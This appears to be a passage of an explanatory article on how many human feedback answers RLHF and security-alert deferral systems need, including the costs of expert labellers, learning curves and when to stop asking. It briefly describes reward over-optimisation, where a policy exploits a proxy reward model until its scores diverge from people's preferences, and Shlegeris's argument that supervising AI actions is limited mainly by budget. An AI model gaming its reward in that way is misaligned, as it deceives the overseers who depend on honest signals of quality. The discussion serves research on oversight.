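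That analysis assumes the developers choose all the pairs in advance. They can train further if they collect fresh feedback in rounds, as Ye and Benton do. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF (2025)* simulated repeated rounds, again with a reward model in place of people. Over-optimisation became less severe with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three. If each round takes 1,000 answers, three rounds take 3,000. The developers can't ask all the questions at the start, because the later ones are about outputs that don't exist yet.

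Ackermann and colleagues tried to avoid some of this work by reweighting the old answers. They give a comparison more weight if the current policy is more likely than the starting policy to produce the two outputs. For example, if each output has become twice as likely, the comparison counts four times as much. Reward models retrained with these weights produced better policies on a summarisation task and a chatbot task, without new labels.

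Reweighting works less well as the policy's outputs move further from those in the old comparisons, because a few comparisons then receive most of the weight. In the error bound Ackermann and colleagues prove, doubling the largest weight can quadruple the number of answers needed for the same guarantee. If the new policy mostly produces outputs unlike those in the old comparisons, the developers have little to reweight and need to ask people again.

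### Checking the result takes answers too

The reward model's score keeps rising after over-optimisation begins, so it can't show when the problem starts. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning (2026)* therefore advises developers to test the final system on human judgements held out from training. Developers must collect these answers in addition to the ones they train on, because a system trained on the test answers would look better on the test than it would on new cases.

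The number of answers a check takes follows from ordinary sampling statistics. Suppose an expert compares outputs from the new system with outputs from the old one, and the new system wins about half the time. Measuring its win rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 385 comparisons. Getting within 3 points takes about 1,070, and within 1 point about 9,600. Comparing ten saved versions of the new system with the old one, to find where quality started to fall, would take about 3,850 comparisons even with the 5-point margin.

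Checking for rare mistakes takes many answers even when the system does well. If an analyst reviews 300 alerts the system dismissed and finds that every dismissal was right, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. For an operations centre that dismisses 10,000 alerts a day, that would be up to 100 wrong dismissals daily. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 reviews with no wrong dismissals.

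### What a pretrained model changes

The bounds suggest that a reward model with thousands of weights needs an enormous number of answers, yet developers get useful results from far fewer, in large part because they start from a pretrained language model. Pretraining reduces how much the model has to learn from the answers, though it doesn't increase the information in each one.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF (2025)* gives a bound that helps show why. The bound applies when the true reward function is one of a known number of candidates and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The number of answers needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If we accept a 5% risk that the bound fails, going from a thousand candidates to a billion requires only about 2.4 times as many answers.

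With *d* weights, though, the number of candidates is vast. If each weight could take just ten values, there would be 10 to the power *d* combinations, so the logarithm grows in proportion to *d*. A large saving therefore has to come from reducing the number of weights that matter. Pretraining can do this because the features of a language model already separate many of the qualities that people care about, and because real outputs don't vary equally in every direction. Zhu and colleagues note that the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually occupy a space with far fewer dimensions than the full list. If sensible answers differed in only 50 independent ways, then by the earlier arithmetic a typical error of 0.1 would take about 20,000 comparisons instead of 1.6 million. (The figure of 50 is only an illustration.)

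The experiment with four datasets gives some evidence. Pukdee and colleagues left the pretrained language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, unchanged and trained only the weights on its features. They reached the accuracies of 74% to 82% described above with 10,000 comparisons. This number is less than 1% of the 1.6 million in the earlier calculation, but the two targets differ, because a reward model can put most pairs in the right order without estimating the gaps to within 0.1. The experiment had no version without pretraining, so it can't show how many answers pretraining saved.

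The bounds also overstate how many answers are needed because they have to hold for every reward function and every set of comparisons that meets their assumptions, including very unfavourable ones. The factor *γ*, for instance, treats every answer as if it came from the pair with the largest possible gap, which contributes the least information. Many pairs in an ordinary dataset are much closer than that.

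Pretraining may help less with a specialist's judgments than these arguments suggest. The model learns its features from general text, so they will be most useful where the expert's distinctions resemble ones that appear often in that text. For example, two security alerts can be almost identical except for one field that makes an analyst suspicious. If the pretrained features barely reflect that field, the model has to learn the difference almost entirely from the analyst's answers.

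Checking the finished system takes as many human comparisons for a pretrained model as for one that started from random behaviour, because the number depends on how precisely the developers want to measure its win rate.

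## What does an expert's feedback cost?

A developer can estimate what a set of human judgements will cost by multiplying a few numbers:

$$\text{pay} = N \times k \times \frac{t}{60} \times w \times (1 + q)$$

Here *N* is the number of cases, *k* is the number of people who judge each case, *t* is the number of minutes one judgement takes, and *w* is the hourly wage. The last factor covers training and quality checks, where *q* is the extra paid time they take as a share of the time spent judging. Recruitment and the margin of any agency that supplies the people are extra.

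Replacing crowd workers with specialists usually raises both *t* and *w*. Because the two multiply, the total grows much faster than the wage does.

### Hourly pay

Many of the published rates for experts come from one company, Mercor, a San Francisco start-up that recruits professionals and sells their work to AI developers. The Swedish business site Dagens PS took the ranges in *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* ("What doctors and lawyers earn for training AI") from Mercor's advertisements and web pages. Staton profiled the company for the *Financial Times*, and the careers site Built In compares offers from several companies. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, published by PYMNTS, relays a Bloomberg report on the rates recruiters are advertising. *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025) is better sourced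 because Bloomberg had seen documents about the OpenAI project it describes.

| Work | Hourly pay | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Simple annotation tasks | $12–25 | Dagens PS |
| AI trainers, industry average | $31 | Dagens PS |
| Software developers at one agency, Mindrift | Up to $55 | Built In |
| Software engineers | Up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| Lawyers | $60–150 | Dagens PS |
| Civil rights attorneys | Up to $400 | PYMNTS |
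| Former investment bankers | $150 | El Chmouri |
| Condensed-matter physicists | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Primary-care physicians | $130–170 | Built In |
| Physicians in general | $110–250 | Dagens PS |
| Radiologists | Up to $375 | Staton |

Advertised rates can be well above what people earn. Dagens PS mentions a company that promised Swedish-speaking annotators €26 an hour or more, while workers on LinkedIn described earning as little as €3. The high rates look more believable for physicians. One doctor who works for Mercor said it pays him about as much per hour as his medical job. A developer would have to offer roughly that much to someone who could spend the hour seeing patients instead.

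Average pay at Mercor also seems to be rising. *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can't learn 'human skills'* (Angelo, 2026) gives an average of $86 an hour, taken from the company's website in January. Dagens PS later found $111. Both are the company's own figures, and the average would also rise if Mercor took on more doctors and fewer linguists.

### How long one judgement takes

Journalists report pay far more often than they report how long each item takes. In the comparisons described earlier, the time ranged from a few seconds for two robot clips to about two minutes or more for two summaries.

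Experts take much longer when they have to write something. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, 2026) describes a Mercor project with several hundred workers. They wrote a question that a user might ask, then an ideal answer, then a detailed list of criteria for judging other answers. Each task took several hours, and someone else reviewed it afterward. OpenAI's bankers each build one financial model a week, according to The Decoder's *Bloomberg: OpenAI trains AI to take on junior banking tasks*. At that pace, 100 bankers would need almost two years to build 10,000 models.

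A buyer can reduce *t* by giving people less time, but this may not save money, because rushed people make more mistakes and mistakes increase the number of answers needed. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert whose client sharply cut the time allowed per task. After that, people weren't paid for any task that ran over the limit.

### Two worked cases

Suppose a developer wants three judgements on each of 10,000 cases, about the size of HelpSteer2-Preference. Crowd workers take two minutes per comparison and earn $20 an hour, which is within the range for simple tasks. Primary-care physicians take 15 minutes per review and earn $150 an hour, the middle of their range. The 15 minutes is an assumption, as is an extra 20% of paid time for training and checks.

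| | Crowd comparisons | Physician reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Minutes per judgement | 2 | 15 |
| Total hours, with 20% extra | 1,200 | 9,000 |
| Hourly pay | $20 | $150 |
| Total pay | $24,000 | $1.35 million |
| Total with a 37% agency margin | $33,000 | $1.85 million |
| Working weeks of 40 hours | 30 | 225 |

The physicians cost 56 times as much as the crowd workers, because each review takes 7.5 times as long and each hour costs 7.5 times as much. A single physician working full time would need more than four years to finish the reviews that thirty crowd workers could finish in a week.

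By a rough estimate, Mercor's clients pay about 37% more than its experts receive. The estimate is based on a Dagens PS report that Mercor pays out more than $4 million a day, or about $1.46 billion a year, and that its annualised gross revenue passed $2 billion in June. The two figures may come from different months, but Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, confirms in the TechCrunch article *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share* that AI laboratories pay more than his company pays its experts.

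These figures depend heavily on the assumption that each review takes 15 minutes. If a review takes 5 minutes, the physicians' pay falls to $450,000 and the work to 75 weeks. If it takes an hour, they rise to $5.4 million and 900 weeks. Using one physician per case instead of three would cut both pay and work by two thirds, but nobody would see which cases physicians disagree on.

A small project is much more manageable. One physician would need 210 hours, including the extra 20%, to do 700 reviews, the number of comparisons used to train most of the simulated robots of 2017. That is about five weeks of work and $31,500. Most organisations could raise the money easily, but many would struggle to spare a physician for that long.

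Lambert puts a small contract for preference data at about $500,000. At the wages, times and margin above, that pays for about 456,000 crowd judgements or 8,100 physician reviews. If three physicians review each case, the contract covers 2,700 cases. If a third of the reviews were unusable, the cost of each usable one would rise by half.

Recruitment can be a large expense for an organisation that does it alone. Some of Mercor's contractors work ten hours a week. At that rate, finishing the 9,000 hours in ten weeks would take 90 physicians. Bianet reports that Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, so finding 90 people would mean screening 4,500 to 9,000. That rate covers every field and may be different for medicine. Mercor uses an AI system to interview applicants, but a hospital that wanted its senior doctors to choose the reviewers would spend more expert time before it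 had any labels.

### Laboratories do buy expert work in bulk

For the companies that train the largest models, $1.85 million is a small purchase. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million every day. At an average of $111 an hour, that is about 36,000 hours, so the physician project would take a quarter of one day's hours.

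Other figures also show a large and growing market. A PitchBook analyst cited in *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) puts the industry at at least $17 billion. The research firm Sacra (*Mercor*) estimates that Mercor's annualised gross revenue rose from $760 million at the end of 2025 to $2 billion in June 2026. *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* (Hornstein and Weinberg) attributes the growth to AI firms' demand for lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs to grade models' answers. On Prolific, a British platform for data work, experts now make up 30% of participants, according to PYMNTS.

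This spending suggests that developers can afford expert feedback. Gold describes Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford and now uses cases from her own practice to question AI models, sometimes as a patient would and sometimes in a doctor's language. When an answer seems misleading, alarmist or unsafe, she writes a better one. Developers presumably find the results useful, since they keep paying people like her at these rates.

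The totals don't show how many judgements the laboratories buy, because some of the money pays for writing test questions and scoring guides, which developers can use many times. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares this work to designing the bar exam, and adds that the contractors sign strict non-disclosure agreements. Outsiders can therefore see that laboratories buy a great many expert hours, but not how much each hour improves a model.

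### Too expensive, or impossible?

Buck Shlegeris (2024) argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that AI is often difficult to supervise because of the price. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to judge an AI's actions that still work when the AI is very capable. Shlegeris describes an AI that takes so many actions that nobody can afford to investigate them all, though a person could understand any one of them after a long enough investigation. Shlegeris thinks this case is more central than the one researchers often use to motivate scalable oversight, in which the actions are too subtle for people to understand at all.

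A commenter on the essay gives the example of an AI that submits a change to a program. The reviewer has to know what the change was meant to do, understand the surrounding code, look at the tests the AI added and check for new vulnerabilities. A competent engineer can do this for one change, but perhaps not for every change the AI submits.

On this view, the budget per action is what matters, because it limits how subtle a problem the reviewers can catch. In the physician example, $1.35 million over 10,000 cases comes to $135 a case, enough for three 15-minute reviews plus training and checks. Over a million cases, the same budget comes to $1.35 a case, enough for 32 seconds of one physician's time. The physicians would then miss a dangerous recommendation that takes ten minutes to recognise, even though any of them could have spotted it with enough time.

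Shlegeris accepts that some actions could be so subtle that checking one would use up the whole project's budget, which would make the check effectively impossible. He finds this implausible for the first AI systems powerful enough to transform society, many of which he expects to be not much smarter than humans. For those systems, a method that lets a reviewer reach the same judgement in half the time is worth having even if it doesn't extend what the reviewer could understand in principle.

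Shlegeris also suggests that if larger models learn more from each label, a developer with a fixed budget may do best to buy far fewer labels and pay much more for each. He offers this as a possibility for researchers to test and gives no data. The $1.35 million could pay for 1,000 cases with seven and a half hours of expert attention each, instead of 10,000 with 45 minutes each. Whether the longer reviews are worth buying presumably depends on the task, since they help only if the shorter ones leave mistakes that matter.

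He also distinguishes between too few labels and labels that come too late. A late answer can leave an AI system waiting for permission to act. It is also less useful for training, because the policy has changed by the time it arrives. Hiring more experts increases the number of labels, but it doesn't shorten a review that takes one person a whole day.

The argument works best where an expert with enough time would reach a sound judgement, and less well where more time doesn't settle the question. Gold reports that Mercor hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon* to write jokes and scoring guides for a model, and ran into disagreement about what is funny. Paying the comedians to work longer wouldn't change what people in other countries find funny.

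Expert time can also become less productive as models improve. Dagens PS describes Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for the company Surge AI. He constructs problems that he is convinced no model will solve for two years, gives them to the latest version of ChatGPT, and gets the solution in half an hour. Even at the same hourly rate, each useful question costs more if he needs more hours to find a problem that the model fails.

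### Costs that money does not remove

Higher pay attracts experts to labelling, but training new ones takes years. Lambert says data suppliers are often limited by how many people they can organise. Customers have to book work in mathematics or coding weeks ahead, and can't easily postpone it, because suppliers plan their workforce weeks or months in advance. Suppliers also favour large orders and well-known customers, so a newcomer may have to wait. Many new teams avoid the problem by using AI feedback or an existing reward model instead of collecting human data.

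Foody says laboratories want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply, according to Dagens PS. He has an obvious interest in saying so. Still, Mercor's average pay has risen, as we would expect if demand exceeded supply.

Giving feedback can also take experts' time away from patients or clients. If physicians gave up 20-minute appointments (an illustrative length) to do the 9,000 hours of reviewing, patients would lose 27,000 appointments. The true loss would probably be smaller, because people do much of this work in their spare time. Bianet's account of the workforce includes people with full-time jobs who label after hours, along with laid-off professionals and recent graduates who can't find other work. An unemployed lawyer who labels takes no time away from clients, though the only specialist on duty might take time away from patients.

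Confidentiality can rule out hired experts. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, consider a company that adapts language models for its customers. Privacy and security rules may allow only a customer's own specialists to see all of that customer's data. The company then can't send difficult cases to outside annotators. It will also struggle to write good instructions for an AI grader, since it can't look through the data to see where the grader goes wrong. For one check, Xu and colleagues have the customer's people judge a sample of under 0.1% of the data without the company seeing it.

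AI laboratories have found a partial way around this. Foody told TechCrunch that businesses don't want to hand over data that would help automate large parts of what they do, so laboratories hire former employees who know how the work is done. A former banker can build a realistic financial model without the bank's files. A former security analyst could explain how to investigate a suspicious login, but couldn't label this week's alerts from a network she can no longer access.

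### Who runs short

A leading laboratory can get expert judgements on general medicine, law, finance or software mostly by budgeting and planning for them. Mercor hires most in these four fields. Each has many qualified people who can work remotely, and much of the work can use invented cases or cases with the names removed. A smaller developer can buy the same kind of work but may have to wait for it, and a $500,000 contract is a much larger share of its budget.

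Experts are even scarcer when only an organisation's own staff can answer. In a security operations centre, for example, whether an alert matters can depend on what a particular machine does and who normally uses it. A specialist hired from outside would have to learn this first, and the centre would have to show them logs that could help an intruder.

The roughly 27,000 queries in the alert-ranking experiment would take real analysts 450 to 2,025 hours over twelve weeks, at the 1 to 4.5 minutes per alert that Jalalvand and colleagues assume. If an analyst costs $60 an hour (an assumed figure), the bill is between $27,000 and $122,000, less than a tenth of the physicians' pay. But a team of five working 40 hours a week each has 2,400 hours in those twelve weeks, so answering the queries would take between 19% and 84% of its time. Some of those answers would replace investigations the analysts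 had to do anyway, and the rest would take time away from alerts still waiting in the queue.

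## How much performance is lost by asking less?

A security team that can't give a fifth of its working hours to training a system could answer fewer of the system's questions. How much performance the system would lose depends on its learning curve, which shows how performance changes with the number of human answers. Most measured curves flatten out, so halving a large number of answers often lowers performance only slightly, but halving a small number can leave too few for the system to learn anything useful.

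### Reward-model accuracy by number of comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues are among the few to have used real people's answers to measure how accuracy changes with the amount of training data. They trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They then tested how often each model chose the labeller's preferred summary in comparisons held back from training. Each doubling of the training data raised this accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points.

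Cutting the comparisons by seven eighths, from 64,000 to 8,000, takes three halvings and loses about 3.3 percentage points. Guessing would score 50%, and labellers agreed with the researchers only 77% of the time, so the useful range is about 27 points. The loss is therefore about an eighth of that range.

A larger reward model can make up for some missing answers. Doubling its size added about 1.8 points. If the two effects are additive, a model about three and a half times as large would recover the 3.3 points. When the answers come from an expert, using a larger model is probably better than collecting more answers.

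*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) covers much smaller budgets. The researchers replaced human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always preferring the higher-scoring one. They then trained smaller reward models on varying amounts of these data.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and optimising against them improved the gold score very little. Above that number, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once didn't change the gold score, while using four times as many fresh comparisons raised it substantially.

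The 2,000-comparison threshold was not much lower for larger reward models than for smaller ones, but Gao and colleagues note that this contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be peculiar to the set-up. The threshold is not a general minimum, because the simulated robots of 2017 learned much simpler tasks from 700 comparisons. The gold model's labels contained no random errors, so an expert who makes mistakes might need to give more than 2,000 answers on broad instructions like those in the Gao experiment.

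### Newer and longer curves

Aouad and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 with newer models and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the answers, and smaller reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. To test each smaller model, the researchers had it pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and the 70-billion-parameter model scored its picks.

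For the smallest reward model, the theoretical curve, which is the square root of a logarithm, explained 99.2% of the variation in the improvement, while a straight line explained 57%. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, which is too close to tell which of the two curves is right for that model. The pattern held when simulated mistakes reversed about a third of the labels.

On this curve, every tenfold cut in answers lowers performance by roughly the same amount. A developer who stops at 30,000 comparisons gets about two thirds of the total improvement between 600 and 300,000, and one who stops at 3,000 gets a little under a third.

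The curve also casts some doubt on the 2,000-comparison threshold. About three of the ten training sizes used to fit the smallest model's curve were below 2,000, and the fit would probably have been worse if the reward model had learned almost nothing at those sizes. Newer pretrained models may therefore start learning from fewer comparisons. However, every prompt in this experiment supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. An expert's 600 answers would normally cover many more prompts and might produce a different curve.

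The way a developer uses the answers can matter more than their number. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a language model with 9 billion parameters on answers from a simulated labeller, a larger reward model that had learned from human feedback. They tested the language model directly, by its win rate against the starting model on 1,000 new prompts. When they collected all the answers before training, they needed more than 200,000 to reach a given win rate. When they instead updated the model after every 64 answers and chose which responses to ask about, they reached the same win rate with fewer than 20,000.

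To project these results further, Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to the win rate *w* after *n* answers:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{n_0}\right)^{-b}$$

The constants *n*₀ and *b* differ between methods. The projection from these curves is that a million answers used in the better way would match a billion collected in advance. The tenfold saving was measured, though with simulated answers. The thousandfold saving is much less certain because it relies on extending the older method's curve to 5,000 times the largest dataset used.

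More answers don't improve every kind of judgement. *WorldPM* (2025) describes reward models with up to 72 billion parameters, trained on 15 million preferences from public forums. Their ability to spot deceptive features rose steadily with the amount of data, but their agreement with the subjective preferences of small groups showed no such trend. Training on the forum data first also improved results after further training on human preference datasets, the smallest of which had 7,000 examples. A developer could likewise train a model on cheap public preferences before asking an expert anything.

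At the bottom of the range, *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) tested direct preference optimisation on sonnets with 65, 97 and 325 preference pairs. The models had already been trained on example sonnets. This further training raised a measure of text overlap by at most 0.28 points, from about 41.5. The 325 pairs gave no improvement, perhaps because they covered only 65 prompts, with slightly different rejected continuations for each. The small models and A-or-B preferences may both have limited the result, and written comments like those Ye and Benton collect could improve performance more with each added answer.

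### A more accurate reward model may not train a better policy

Stiennon's 3.3 points measure how well a reward model predicts people's choices. The developer wants a good policy, and the reward model's accuracy is only loosely related to the policy's quality. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports a weak positive correlation between the two, and finds that reward models with similar accuracy can produce policies of different quality. In the experiments of *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones, although other models, rather than people, judged the policies.

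Part of the explanation is that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. A reward model could rank every pair of answers correctly but give almost the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write, and low scores only to gibberish. The policy would then get hardly any signal about which of its usual answers are better.

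Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this spread by the variance of the scores over the policy's own outputs. They prove that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of this variance, so the lower bound is ten times as high when the variance is a thousandth as large. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a learned reward could work better than training on the true one when the learned reward separated the policy's outputs more widely.

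Slow training uses more computing, but computing is usually cheaper than an expert's time. A developer with few expert answers should therefore be careful about buying more just to make the reward model more accurate. It might get more from the answers it has by training for longer or choosing a different reward model, but it has to test the policy to find out.

### Asking only when progress stalls

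A system can also use fewer answers by asking only when it seems to need help. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025) tested this with a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube placed at random on a table. When the robot asked for help, an oracle (a source of correct answers) chose its action for that step.

One experiment compared four rules for when a robot asks for human feedback, each over 50,000 time steps of training. The robot never asked, asked at random moments, asked at every step, or asked only when its progress had worsened or stalled. Under the last rule, it also had to wait a while after each query before asking again.

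| When the robot asked | Successful grasps | Share of query budget used | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 0 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 0.63 |
| Always | 100% | 26.6% | 1.33 |
| When progress stalled | 100% | 13.2% | 0.66 |

Asking half as often did not reduce final success. Random asking did equally well with slightly fewer queries, so the saving came from asking less often rather than from choosing when to ask. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H attribute this to the simplicity of the task. The robot's only input was the cube's two coordinates, and it received extra reward for getting closer, so help was useful at almost any time. They expect the selective rule to do better on harder tasks but haven't tested this yet.

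The result is weak evidence about training with a scarce expert. The paper describes the oracle as human but reports no human participants, so a program evidently gave the answers. If the robot that always asked did so at every training step, as the rule implies, it made 50,000 queries, and half as many would still be about 25,000. None of the four versions came close to using up its budget, so the experiment can't show how quickly success falls when answers run out.

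The paper also reports each robot's total reward after subtracting 0.05 for every query. Always asking scored highest at 198.4, followed by random asking at 196.6 and selective asking at 192.4. The penalty was too small for asking less to improve the score.

### When to stop asking

A simple model shows how the best number of answers depends on their price. Excess error is the error beyond what would remain after unlimited answers. Suppose it falls as *A*/*n*ᵃ, where *n* is the number of answers, *A* sets the size of the error and *a* sets how quickly it falls. The curve Asghari and colleagues fitted has this shape, but it describes the share of comparisons the policy loses instead of the error.

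If removing one unit of error is worth *V* and each answer costs *c*, the developer wants to minimise the cost of the remaining error plus the cost of the answers:

$$\frac{AV}{n^a} + cn$$

One more answer removes about *aA*/*n*ᵃ⁺¹ of error. It's worth buying as long as that reduction is worth more than *c*. The two are equal at

$$n^* = \left(\frac{aAV}{c}\right)^{1/(a+1)}$$

If *a* = 0.5, four times as many answers halve the excess error. If each answer then costs 50 times as much, the best number of answers to buy falls by a factor of 50^(2/3), or about 14. Total spending still rises about 3.7-fold, because the price rises by more than the number of answers falls. The excess error also rises about 3.7-fold.

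In an invented example, the excess error is 10% after 100 answers and 1% after 10,000, so *A* is 1. Each percentage point of error costs $20,000, so *V* is $2 million.

| | Answers at $1 | Answers at $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Best number of answers | 10,000 | 737 |
| Spending on answers | $10,000 | $36,800 |
| Remaining excess error | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| Cost of that error | $20,000 | $73,700 |
| Total cost | $30,000 | $110,500 |

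A developer who kept to the old $10,000 budget could buy only 200 of the expensive answers. The excess error would be 7.1% and the total cost about $151,000. Buying 10,000 answers as before would raise the total cost to $520,000.

At the best stopping point, spending always equals *a* times the cost of the remaining error. With *a* = 0.5, the developer should keep asking until it has spent half of what the remaining error costs. If it has spent $5,000 and the remaining error still costs $50,000, it's too early to stop.

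The flatter the learning curve, the more it makes sense to cut the number of answers when their price rises. With *a* = 0.1, a 50-fold price rise reduces the best number of answers 35-fold, while spending and remaining error each rise 1.4-fold. On a curve like Stiennon's, where each doubling of the number of answers adds the same number of accuracy points, the best number falls 50-fold and spending stays the same. Starting from 64,000 comparisons, that would leave 1,280 and lower accuracy by about 6 points, if the curve held that far below the smallest dataset in the study.

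### Thresholds and rare errors

The formula assumes that every answer helps a little. Gao's reward models learned almost nothing from their first 2,000 answers. If a system learns nothing from its first 2,000, buying 737 wastes $36,800, and the developer has to choose between buying none and buying at least 2,000. At $50 each, 2,000 answers cost $100,000 and leave an excess error of 2.2%, which costs another $45,000. Buying them is worthwhile only if the untrained system's excess error is above about 7.2%.

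The formula also counts every error equally. Suppose one alert in 1,000 is a real intrusion. A system that dismissed every alert would be wrong only 0.1% of the time but would be useless. If the expert answers about 737 randomly picked alerts, there is a 48% chance that none of them is an intrusion. The system would then have no evidence about the most harmful mistake, even though its average error might rise only from 1% to 3.7%, as in the table.

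A developer can apply the formula separately to each kind of error, with a much higher *V* for missed intrusions, but it then needs estimates of *A* and *a* for cases it has hardly seen. Even for common cases, estimating them requires training on several amounts of data and testing each resulting model, which takes more of the expert's time.

### A small budget also weakens the check on training

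The newer curves report results from a well-chosen stopping point. Aouad and colleagues used the number of candidate responses at which the true score peaked. When Asghari and colleagues trained on answers collected in advance, they saved the policy every 160 batches and kept the version with the highest win rate on a separate set of 1,000 test prompts. With 200,000 answers in batches of 64, this gives about 20 versions. If they scored every version on every test prompt, they used about 20,000 verdicts to choose one, as many as the more efficient method needed for training. A simulated labeller can easily supply those verdicts, but an expert's would come out of the same budget as the training answers.

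Suppose a developer reserves a fifth of the expert's answers for testing. With 10,000 answers, the developer has 2,000 test comparisons, enough to measure a win rate near 50% to within about 2 percentage points. With 737 answers, the developer has 147 test comparisons and a margin of about 8 points. Splitting those 147 among ten saved versions leaves about 15 each and a margin of 25 points, so a version that wins 60% of its comparisons would be hard to tell from one that wins 40%.

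A smaller budget also raises the risk of over-optimisation, which was worse in Gao and colleagues' experiments when the reward model had less training data. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers judge summaries from policies optimised to different degrees against a reward model. With more optimisation, the summaries improved at first and then got worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Gao and colleagues say they used a "gold" reward model in place of human labellers because measuring such curves with human labels was too expensive. Measuring them with specialists would cost even more.

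Methods that train without a reward model, such as direct preference optimisation, still need a check. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same rise and fall in these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge.

When the check is too coarse to find the peak, stopping early is usually the safer mistake. Gao and colleagues found that, under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

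$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where *d* is the square root of the divergence from the starting policy and *α* and *β* are constants fitted to the data. On this curve, a policy that stops at half the best distance keeps about 85% of the possible gain. One that goes twice as far as it should keeps 61%, and one that goes 2.7 times as far loses all of it.

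## What happens when the teacher is a security analyst?

In a security operations centre, the number of analysts on duty limits how much feedback a learning system can get. The analysts don't have more time when more alerts arrive, and each question from the system takes some of the time they have.

Detection tools raise an alert when they record something that could be part of an attack, such as a sign-in with unfamiliar properties. Organisations often receive more than 10,000 alerts a day, according to Jalalvand and colleagues. Junior analysts sort through them and pass the worrying ones to colleagues who investigate further. Very few turn out to matter. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement from one large centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in 10,000,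 were linked to a real attack.

Alert ranking moves the most serious alerts to the top of the queue, usually by giving each one a priority level. The right level often depends on where the alert comes from. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) gives the example of a network where scanning software constantly sets off a certain kind of alert. The alert is usually harmless there but likely to be malicious in a quieter network.

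### How the deferral system works

Jalalvand and colleagues call their system L2DHF, for "learning to defer with human feedback". Its classifier combines four machine-learning models to set priorities for alerts, and a deferral agent then accepts each priority or sends the alert to the analyst. Before an alert reaches the agent, the system looks for a match in a store of every alert that the analyst has checked so far. If it finds one, it uses the stored priority without asking the analyst. It sorts the remaining alerts by the classifier's priority, so that the agent considers the most serious ones first.

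The store also supplies most of the agent's information about an alert. The researchers condense each alert into a few numerical features. For each feature, the agent receives the priority the analyst gave to stored alerts with the same value, or a code for "unknown" if no stored alerts match or their priorities differ. One answer from the analyst therefore produces a reward once but can inform many later decisions. A wrong answer would also have repeated effects, because the design has no way to revise the store.

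The table compares the rewards for all five priorities with the fixed loss of 5 points for an unnecessary deferral. The third column gives the chance of a classifier error above which deferring gains points on average.

| True priority | Reward for deferring a misjudged alert | Deferring pays above | Assumed review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 9 | 36% | 4.5 minutes |
| High | 7 | 42% | 3.5 minutes |
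| Medium | 5 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| Low | 3 | 63% | 1.5 minutes |
| Normal | 1 | 83% | 1 minute |

The penalty for an unnecessary deferral is the same whether it takes one minute of the analyst's time or four and a half. The analyst's time affects the experiment only as an hourly limit. Once that time runs out, the remaining alerts keep the priority the classifier gave them.

### Accepted alerts bring no labels

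Accepting an alert always earns the agent a reward of zero and brings no label, so the agent gets no signal when it accepts a mistake. If the classifier keeps rating one kind of intrusion as normal, the agent can discover the error only by deferring one of these alerts to the analyst, which takes some of the analyst's time.

L2DHF gets some of this information by acting at random. The agent chooses a random action 75% of the time at first, about 21% after 500 hours and 7% by the end of the run. If random choices are split evenly between accepting and deferring, the agent still sends about 3% of the alerts it receives to the analyst at random at the end. Most of these reviews only confirm the classifier's priority, but without them the agent could go on accepting the same mistake indefinitely.

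Random deferrals can reveal mistakes only among alerts that reach the agent. On one of the two datasets, the researchers withheld from the agent every alert the classifier rated normal, because it made no mistakes on normal alerts. They knew this because the dataset comes with correct labels. A real centre would need people to check a large sample of those alerts before withholding them, and to keep checking as attacks changed.

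### Twelve simulated weeks

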